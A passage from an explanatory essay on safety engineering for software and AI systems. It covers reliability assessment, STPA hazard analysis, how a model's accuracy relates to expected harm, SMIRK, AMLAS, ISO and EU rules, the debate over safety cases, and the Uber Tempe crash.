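One option is to require less reliability from the software. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how assessors dealt with them. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim it was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on up to 1 demand in 1,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 realistic test demands without a failure, which is feasible. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

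Littlewood and Rushby show how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the complex system fails on a random demand with probability *p*A, and *p*B is the probability that the simple one contains any design fault that could ever make it fail. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B. With *p*A at 1 in 1,000 and *p*B at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

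Multiplying is valid here because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't, however hard the demand. But assessors don't know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and one misunderstanding about the reactor could make both estimates too low.

A mathematical proof that a program matches its formal specification can support the claim of perfection, because it covers every input, including those that no test would reach. But the program can still fail if the specification or the assumptions about the hardware are wrong.

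Operating experience also provides evidence. By 2012, Airbus flight controls that used backups of a different design had flown for a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that had those backups. But even 100 million hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 46 times the aviation target. This evidence also comes only after passengers have taken the risk. Test mileage for driverless cars raises the same problem.

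Bayesian methods combine a record of failure-free running with prior evidence about, for example, the program's design or its developers. Without such evidence, the record proves little. If an assessor starts out considering all failure rates equally plausible, then after *t* failure-free hours the probability that the program will run another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). On that assumption, a program that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of doing so for another year.

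Stronger initial beliefs make the same record more persuasive. Suppose an assessor thinks a protection program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1 demand in 1,000. The faulty version would get through 4,600 demands without a failure only 1% of the time, so after such a run the probability that the program is perfect rises to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%.

But the assessor assumed from the start that the program could not be one that fails once in a million demands. Such a program would almost certainly have passed the tests too, so much of the final confidence comes from that assumption.

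In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) reduce this problem by asking assessors to state only beliefs for which they have strong evidence. An assessor might state only that they are 90% confident that a program fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. The method finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with this statement. Before any testing, the assessor can claim only an 81% probability that the program will handle its next 1,000 demands without failing. After 4,600 failure-free demands, this probability rises to about 90%.

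This calculation still assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, for example, a bad program can easily pass a long test that falls between two clusters. Their method lets assessors include doubts about independence in the calculation, but the resulting claim is weaker.

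### What a known failure rate would leave open

Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, they can use a well-supported failure rate to show whether a program needs an independent backup and how often the backup will have to work. The rate could also replace the kind of unjustified number that the Therac-25's maker put in its fault tree.

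Engineers could know a program's exact failure rate and still not know whether it was safe. A program with a failure rate of zero would always meet its requirements, but the requirements could still be dangerous, as they were for Ariane 5's guidance units. If the rate were above zero, engineers would also need to know which failures are dangerous. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a cooling function that fails to respond when a sensor briefly reports a false temperature spike. This counts against the function's reliability, although the reactor was never in danger.

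Littlewood and Rushby count only violations of critical properties taken from the safety case as failures, because detailed requirements "are often wrong." The list of properties can still be incomplete, and testing against it cannot reveal what is missing.

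## How are hazards found when no component has failed?

Many of the methods engineers use to find the dangers missing from such a list before an accident begin by asking what might break. That question would not have exposed the danger in Ariane 5, whose guidance units had not broken. Leveson therefore developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and, from it, a method of hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

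### Safety as a control problem

Investigators commonly explain an accident as a chain of events, each of which had to happen for the next to follow. For example, an object appears in front of a car, the driver brakes, the car skids into a tree, and the impact throws the driver out. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, objects that the choice of which events and conditions to include is subjective. One investigator might emphasize the wet road, another the lack of anti-lock brakes, and another the driver's speed. Chains also leave little room for feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause. For instance, if a company skips inspections and nothing goes wrong, its managers may see that as a reason to skip more. Because the events in a chain are nearly always failures or human errors, an analyst who looks for chains can miss accidents in which every part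 worked.

In 1995 Leveson proposed fixing the chain-of-events model by adding two levels above the events, one for the conditions that allowed them and one for the weaknesses in organizations, management or society behind those conditions. When she applied this model to eight aerospace accidents, it made omissions and biases easier to spot but gave little help in choosing what to include. She concluded that a different kind of model was needed.

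STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller is anything that steers a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a government regulator. It sends commands, which Leveson calls control actions, and receives feedback. It also needs a process model, which is its picture of the process. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) includes in this model the current state of the process and how that state can change. A thermostat's model might be only that the room is at 18 degrees and that the heater will warm it.

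An accident happens when the controllers do not enforce one of the system's safety constraints. Thomas (2013) points out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that this is often because a controller's model of the process is wrong. Mars Polar Lander's program probably stopped the engines because it had recorded a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air. STAMP also covers broken parts, since a stuck valve is one way to lose control of a process. It covers gradual change too, such as the Therac-25's operators learning to press "P" after every interruption.

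Almost any accident can be described in hindsight as a loss of control, so accident reports cannot confirm that STAMP is right. A better test is whether STAMP helps engineers find hazards before an accident happens.

### Working through one command

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides STPA into four steps, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it on real projects. The following example uses an invented radiotherapy machine that, like the Therac-25, has an electron mode and an X-ray mode.

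The analyst begins by defining the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are a radiation injury to a patient or staff member, and a tumor that grows because treatment did not work. The hazards include a beam whose strength does not match the equipment in its path, a beam that strikes healthy tissue outside the treatment area, a dose too small to treat the tumor, and a staff member in the room while the beam is on.

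The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes it as a hierarchy in which the parts with more power of command are nearer the top. In the clinic it might look like this:

| Controller | Commands it sends | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Prescription | Scans, reports of side effects |
| Operator | Treatment settings, request to start | Console messages, video and sound from the room |
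| Program | Turntable position, beam strength, "beam on" | Turntable switches, dose sensors |

A fuller diagram would add the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator. Leveson's 2004 report applies STPA to the public water system in Ontario, Canada, including its managers and government regulators.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, which the table applies to the program's "beam on" command.

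| How the command could be unsafe | "Beam on" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The program does not start a prescribed treatment, and the tumor keeps growing. |
| Given in the wrong state | The beam comes on at X-ray strength without the X-ray target in its path. |
| Given too early or too late | The beam comes on before the staff have left, or after the patient has moved. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The patient receives only part of the dose, or more than the prescribed dose. |

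"Given in the wrong state" covers many situations, which can be listed systematically. Suppose the prescription is for electrons or X-rays, the turntable has the magnets, the X-ray target or the mirror in the beam's path, and the beam strength is low or high. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Only two are right: electrons with the magnets and low strength, and X-rays with the target and high strength. The program must not turn the beam on in the other ten.

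The fourth step is to find scenarios that could cause each unsafe command. The program might turn on the beam at X-ray strength with the magnets in place because a switch has stuck and reported the wrong position, which an ordinary fault tree would probably include. But the program's record of the machine's state can also be wrong when nothing has broken. The operator may correct the entry while the program is preparing the beam, as happened in the Tyler overdoses. The turntable then moves, but the beam keeps the strength chosen for X-rays.

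The operator's picture can be wrong too. In Tyler, the console wrongly suggested an underdose, and the operator started the beam again.

These scenarios lead to the safety constraint that the beam must be off unless the current prescription, the turntable position and the beam strength all match. A circuit independent of the program can help enforce this by cutting the beam's power whenever the strength is high and the X-ray target is out of the path. The circuit cannot check the beam against the prescription, so the program must also repeat its checks after every correction.

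A careful engineer could arrive at the same circuit with a software fault tree, which also works backwards from a hazard. STPA differs mainly in applying a fixed set of questions to every command, whether a person or a program gives it.

### When a model outlines the tumor

Suppose the clinic now adds a trained model that outlines the tumor on a scan. A clinician approves the outline, and the machine aims the beam at the area inside it. Clinicians who draw outlines by hand also make mistakes, but they have to study the scan in order to draw anything. With the model, there are two new commands to analyze:

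| How the command could be unsafe | Model proposes an outline | Clinician approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model leaves out a second, smaller tumor. | The clinician delays a correct outline while the tumor grows. |
| Given in the wrong state | The model outlines healthy tissue. | The clinician approves an outline that includes part of the spinal cord. |
| Given too early or too late | The model uses a scan from before the patient's surgery. | The clinician approves the outline before checking the whole scan. |
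| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because the model gives each outline only once. | The approval stays in force for weeks after the tumor has shrunk. |

In most of these cases the beam circuit would not help, because the beam would have the right strength for the equipment in its path but would hit the wrong tissue.

A clinician might approve a bad outline because the last hundred were good. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned. The clinician may not learn that the outline was bad, because some side effects appear months later and nobody may connect them to it. The model's test score may not show how dangerous an error is either. If it measures overlap with an expert's outline, wrongly including a strip of fat lowers the score as much as wrongly including an equal strip of spinal cord.

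Analysts usually cannot read a trained model's rules as they could an ordinary program's, so they may be unable to explain why it would draw a particular bad outline. They can still assume that it sometimes will, and require that the machine not use an outline until a clinician has compared it with the whole scan. To help enforce this, the software could first show the scan without the outline, have the clinician mark the tumor's edge in several places, and warn if the marks and the outline disagree. These steps would reduce the time the model saves, which may be why the clinic bought it.

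### Does STPA find more than older methods?

*An STPA Primer* (2013), a guide by proponents of the method, claims that STPA finds all the causes that older techniques find, and more. Several early studies support this. Leveson's 2004 report compares an STPA analysis of TCAS II, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, with a high-quality fault tree by the research organization MITRE, and finds the STPA analysis more complete. According to Kim's *STPA to Subsea*, two people spent three months analyzing the US missile defense system, which had already been through standard analyses, and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. On a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found everything in the existing fault tree and additional hazards.

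These results show that STPA can find dangers that earlier analyses missed. They are weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, because a second analysis will often find something new whatever the method. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that people who helped develop STPA had carried out earlier comparisons with older methods.

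The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, sponsored a more demanding test on a system that pumps cooling water into a nuclear reactor at high pressure. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes the test as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. Leveson has said in lectures that only STPA found it. Analysts in a blind study cannot work towards a known answer, but a single accident gives each method only one chance to succeed. EPRI also concluded, more cautiously, that no single method in its existing form could deal with all the hazards of digital control systems. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees.

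### A controlled experiment

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component could fail and work forwards to the consequences. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different controller (for train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance), and had two hours for each analysis.

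| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all software safety requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average share of requirement types found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant. STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so the extra time may explain part of its advantage. It produced almost twice as many requirements as fault trees did, in 32% more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

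The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method found it. If so, the figures only compare the lengths of the lists. They don't show what share of the necessary requirements each method found, or whether the extra requirements on a longer list would prevent serious accidents. The researchers also had only three group reports for each method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

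### A comparison with little difference

Sulaman and colleagues studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher analyzed it with STPA, and another then analyzed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without seeing the first results. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, and the two analyses took roughly the same time.

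The paper's text says that both methods found 13 of the same hazards and that STPA alone found 9. But its item-by-item comparison matches 13 of the FMEA hazards to 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. By that count, STPA alone found 11 hazards and FMEA alone found 8.

The eight hazards that STPA missed contradict the claim that it finds everything older methods find, at least when ordinary analysts use it. In one, the brakes fail to switch from automatic to manual control, which could cause a crash, and no failure in the FMEA received a higher risk score. In another, an attacker sends the system false measurements. STPA did give more detailed causes, including delayed messages, and it alone found some hazards that arose from interactions between components.

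Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results and complemented each other well. Only one analyst applied each method, so any differences in the results could be due to the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst had much more industrial experience. The system also involved little human input, so the study was a poor test of how well the methods find human errors.

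We can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA found 21 hazards, or 19 after merging the pairs that match a single STPA hazard. It found half of the hazards on the STPA list. If it also found half of all hazards, the total was about 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so both would have missed about 8. This assumes that they found hazards independently, which is as doubtful here as it was for programs written by separate teams. The estimate is too low if both found the same easy hazards, and too high if the methods tend to find different kinds of hazard.

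Overall, the evidence favors adding STPA to the older methods, but not replacing them, when a system has a lot of software. A document published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, supports the similarly limited claim that STPA can be more effective for hazards with systemic causes.

### The dispute over probabilities

The most common criticism of STPA is that it does not estimate how likely an accident is. A manager who receives 40 scenarios but can deal with only 10 needs a way to choose among them, and regulators in some industries set numerical targets. STPA has no equivalent to the scoring in FMEA, where analysts can score each failure from 1 to 5 for its severity, its probability and how hard it is to detect, and then multiply the scores to get a number from 1 to 125.

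Leveson replies that nobody can know the probability of a design flaw or a mistaken belief the way engineers know how often a relay sticks, and argues that low estimates have repeatedly reassured decision makers before accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she suggests considering a hazard's severity and how well designers could control it, which they can judge before the system has any operating record.

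The collision avoidance study illustrates her point. The analyst gave the attack with false measurements the highest severity score, 5, but the lowest probability score, so its total was only 15. Sulaman and colleagues call such totals sometimes misleading. The low probability was also largely a guess, since an attacker can choose when to strike and may try again after succeeding once.

But Leveson's argument is much weaker for parts whose failures are well documented. If two relays cost the same and one sticks ten times as often, it would be unreasonable to ignore the difference. Engineers also need some idea of likelihood to decide whether another safeguard is worth its cost, even if they express it only as "rare" or "frequent". The US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, has proposed combining STPA with probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers calculate how likely various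 accidents are. This is a sensible compromise because engineers can use the calculation to identify the equipment that matters most, then use STPA to look for ways software might disable it.

### Effort, skill and completeness

Critics also object to the effort STPA requires. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, a command can occur in more than a million combinations, so analysts have to group them or use software. Fleming, Leveson and colleagues argue that STPA can still take less work than FMEA, because FMEA starts with a list of every failure, including many that could never cause an accident, while analysts using STPA can stop tracing causes once they find an effective safeguard. Their analysis of a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. Independent evidence on effort is mixed, since STPA took longer in the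 Stuttgart experiment and about the same time in the collision avoidance study.

The results also depend on the analyst. Sulaman and colleagues write that STPA does not require much experience, but Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, warns that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. The new approach is for the fourth step, finding scenarios, which Sulaman and colleagues rated as hard. Leveson similarly complains that event chains depend heavily on which events the investigator chooses. STPA reduces this freedom by having the analyst ask the same questions about every command, but the analyst still decides what goes into the diagram. If the diagram of the radiotherapy clinic leaves out the microphone in the treatment room, no later step will prompt anyone to ask what happens when it breaks.

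For the same reason, STPA can't prove that an analysis is complete. Leveson doesn't expect any method to do so, and writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed everything can be foreseen and prevented. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect list, but it also means that finishing an STPA analysis doesn't show that a system is safe.

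## What does a model's accuracy say about the safety of the system that uses it?

A developer can easily measure how often a trained model is right, but people who might be hurt by a product need to know how much harm it will do. That depends on the model's accuracy, which cases it gets wrong, and the system around it.

### From accuracy to expected harm

Suppose engineers sort the cases a model will meet into situations, such as a pedestrian in plain view or one half hidden by a parked van. For each situation *i*, they need four numbers:

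- *p*ᵢ, the share of all cases that belong to it
- *e*ᵢ, the chance that the model makes an error in it
- *g*ᵢ, the chance that the error gets past the other safeguards
- *s*ᵢ, the average harm if it does

The expected harm per case is the sum over all situations:

H = Σ *p*ᵢ *e*ᵢ *g*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

The model's accuracy is 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ *e*ᵢ, which leaves out the safeguards and the severity. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, likewise defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. The definition comes from MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard.

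Two hypothetical models do a task in which one case in 100 is critical, meaning that an error could kill someone. Errors in the other 99 are only a nuisance. Model A is 99% accurate but errs on 10% of critical cases, while Model B is 98% accurate but errs on only 1% of them.

| Per million cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Critical errors | 1,000 | 100 |
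| Critical errors left by a safeguard that catches 99% | 10 | 1 |
| Critical errors left by a safeguard that catches half | 500 | 50 |

B makes twice as many errors as A but a tenth as many critical ones. Without a safeguard, B is safer if a critical error is more than about 12 times as bad as a routine one. A might be better for sorting holiday photos, where no error is much worse than another.

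The safeguard can matter more than the choice of model. Model A with the good safeguard lets through 10 critical errors, while model B on its own makes 100. But a safeguard is much weaker if it tends to miss the same cases the model gets wrong. A second model trained on the same pictures may miss the same half-hidden pedestrians, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A safeguard can have this weakness and still have a high overall catch rate. If it caught all 9,000 of A's routine errors and half of its critical ones, its overall catch rate would be 95%, but 500 critical errors would get through.

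Accuracy is a better guide to safety when engineers compare two versions of a model in the same system. If the new version makes fewer errors in every situation, and people still check its output as carefully, the expected harm falls. Higher average accuracy does not guarantee this, because the new version may make more errors in the few situations where errors do the most harm.

The formula covers only the situations that somebody has listed, and it counts only harm that begins with a model error.

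### A pedestrian detector in simulation

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports unusually complete test results for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object on a collision course, the car brakes if a trained model identifies the object as a pedestrian from a camera image. The conditions were easy, with clear daylight, a country road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

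In 139,526 test images, the model failed to detect a pedestrian 191 times. But 169 of these misses were among the 778 images in which the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture, entering or leaving the camera's view. The model missed 22% of the pedestrians in those images and less than 0.02% of the others. Like Model A, it did very well on average but badly on a small group of cases. One missed image does not necessarily cause an accident, because the camera takes ten images a second, but several misses in a row would delay the braking.

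The developers also worried about "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged that a driver could brake for a pedestrian the system had missed but could do almost nothing about a sudden unnecessary stop. They therefore added an anomaly detector, which rejects images that look too different from the training images.

On a separate set of images, the anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 meters from 330 to 23. It also raised missed pedestrians within 50 meters from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images. The requirements allowed up to 7%.

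Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of a male construction worker. The other pedestrians in this set were a businesswoman and a child. None of the training pictures showed a construction worker, which may be why the detector treated the figure as an anomaly. On a real road, a safeguard with this flaw would be least reliable for road construction workers, who spend their working day next to traffic.

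The developers then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, several of them with the construction worker. It started braking at the first opportunity every time, so the misses in single images did not visibly delay it. The system also passed a second round of 25 scenarios with slightly different speeds and distances. Even if these had been random samples of real driving, 50 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

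In two of the first 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian anyway. One pedestrian started 20 meters ahead and ran toward the car, which was traveling at 16 meters per second, and the brakes barely slowed the car. A more accurate model could not have helped, because the model had made no error. Both runs still met the test's criterion, which required the system to start braking.

### Giving the model less to do

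Engineers can also reduce the harm without improving the model, by making safety depend on it less. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, recommend this to the US Navy because it can avoid a detailed code analysis that engineers probably can't do for a trained model. The military safety standard MIL-STD-882E grades software by how much control it has, and requires this analysis if the software could cause a catastrophe with little or no independent backup. With enough backup, the software falls into a lower grade that does not require the analysis.

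Their fictional test case is a pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages and use image recognition to find the recipient. Giving a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic. The Navy could try to make the recognition nearly perfect, but it could also put a lock on the package that opens only with the recipient's code. The lock would not change the model's accuracy, but it would greatly reduce *g*, the chance that an error gets past the other safeguards.

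### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

If a model has an important role, engineers need to work out what it must do and how well. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out the best-known method for this. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, derive requirements for the model, and build a safety case to show that the model meets them.

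Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure of performance, because errors differ in their effects. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. They also let engineers set less demanding requirements for the model when a conventional component backs it up. If a person is the backup instead, engineers must allow for automation bias.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows one hazard through all six stages, using illustrative figures. The hazard is that a self-driving car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction.

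1. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car will pass gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. They also work out how far away the car must detect a sign in order to stop comfortably. The result is a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of video frames taken within 80 meters. Because stopping for no reason is dangerous too, they limit false detections to less than 1% of frames.
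2. They translate these requirements into measures that developers can use in training and testing. The model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors in locating the sign. It must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
3. They specify the data. If the pictures come from Germany and the car is for Britain, someone must remove the signs that Britain does not use. If too few pictures show heavy rain, the developers add artificial ones.
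4. The developers train many candidate models and choose among those that meet the requirements, weighing missed signs against false detections. They record the reasons for each choice.
5. Separate engineers test the chosen model on pictures its developers have never seen, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a half-hidden sign. They also find out how thick the fog must be before the score falls below 0.90.
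6. The developers install the model in the car. Its computer may need a compressed version that stores numbers less precisely, so the engineers repeat the tests. They also monitor the model in use, in case the assumptions behind the earlier stages stop being true.

The wording of the first requirement matters because a model could average 95% detection over all frames by detecting 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the other. A car takes many frames of each sign, and if misses were independent, the model would miss ten in a row only about once in 10 trillion times. But a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Engineers need to apply the requirement to each sign or limit consecutive misses, as Borg and colleagues did by restricting how often SMIRK could miss a pedestrian more than once in five images.

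The second stage is also difficult, because models can reach the same mean average precision with different mixtures of missed signs and false detections. The engineers must therefore show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy the original requirements. The example also has 1,728 combinations of conditions, from four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of light, obstruction and damage. Some of these combinations can't occur, but developers will still struggle to collect enough pictures of the rest.

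AMLAS covers only the model and the component that contains it. The safety case includes an explicit assumption that somebody else has correctly identified the system's safety requirements. If the hazard analysis missed a danger, the engineers could complete all six stages of AMLAS without finding it. Paterson and colleagues therefore tell users to combine AMLAS with methods that cover the whole system. They designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labeled examples, not for large language models.

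They also report a hazard that appeared only after a model was in use. An AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue as affected, and the result would still count as a correct diagnosis.

Any test score has two other limits. Developers use machine learning largely for tasks that nobody can fully specify, so the data must serve as part of the specification. A score is also good evidence only while the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

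### Standards and law

The older safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when nothing has malfunctioned, for example because a camera cannot distinguish a pedestrian from the background. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behavior and change the design if the risk is too high. They test the system in the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for new ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous scenario they haven't found, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. This estimate is necessarily rough, but making it forces them to consider what their tests may have missed. The SMIRK team used ISO 21448 to analyze the system and AMLAS to gather evidence about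 the model, and found that the two worked well together.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses dangerous behavior of the vehicle, including behavior caused by inadequate output from an AI component. It covers requirements, data, design safeguards, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026.

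The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate duties for accuracy and for risk, so the provider of a high-risk AI system can't satisfy the law with high accuracy alone. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate for their purpose but sets no minimum score. Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Article 9 requires them to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce those risks throughout the system's life.

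The Act originally required most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The two articles do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars, which come under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

### Do safety cases invite bias?

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 both rely on a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough, and some AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects to using safety cases to certify systems. She points out that people can always argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence and overlook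 the rest. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work.

Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, should have identified this danger but did not. Many of the people who worked on the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the job as paperwork.

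This strongly supports the charge of bias. But Leveson goes too far in saying that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also blamed flaws in the aircraft's design and years of cuts and reorganization at the Ministry of Defence. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

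Paterson and colleagues argue that safety cases are particularly useful for new technologies. With no established practice to follow, developers have to explain why they think their system is safe, and putting the argument in writing exposes their assumptions. Kapusta and colleagues add that a safety case can bring together evidence from teams that usually work separately. For instance, a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without knowing that an attacker could fool its vision and make it move dangerously.

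Another reply is that dropping the written argument would not remove the bias. An official who approves a system must have some reason for thinking it safe, and outsiders can challenge that reason more easily if it is written down. This is a good reason to write the argument down, but not a reason to trust it. Paterson and colleagues also cite the long use of safety cases in aerospace, railways, defense and nuclear power. This history shows that many regulators value safety cases, but it doesn't show that safety cases have prevented accidents.

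SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Its verification team concluded that the model and its anomaly detector met all the requirements. But one requirement allowed the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, and with the anomaly detector it did so in 2.3%. This counted as a pass only because the results table gave the limit as 3%. The developers' log of known weaknesses lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and trouble recognizing anomalies at close range, but not the construction worker. They may have looked less closely at results that had already passed. But they published the requirements and the figures for each group of pedestrians, so outsiders can find both problems.

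The developers' explanation of why a system is safe is useful, but someone else should be responsible for looking for ways it could be unsafe. An independent reviewer needs more than the finished safety case, because it will not include hazards that its authors never considered. The reviewer should also do a separate hazard analysis, starting from the harm the system could cause.

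## Do driverless cars become safe as their software makes fewer errors?

Driverless cars have the longest public accident record of any machines that use trained models to see. That record includes two accidents that investigators reconstructed in detail. Waymo's cars have also driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

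On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, uses the car's records to show how the software interpreted the woman:

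| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
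| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was moving at about 20 m/s, and Uber let the software brake at up to 7 m/s², reaching that limit over 1.4 seconds. The car would have covered about 26 meters while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped. At its original speed it covered those 42 meters in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it reached her. The software first detected her about 3.5 seconds before that point.

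The software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to keep false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had not designed it to do so just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

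The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two radar systems would interfere with each other, and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its own brake switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

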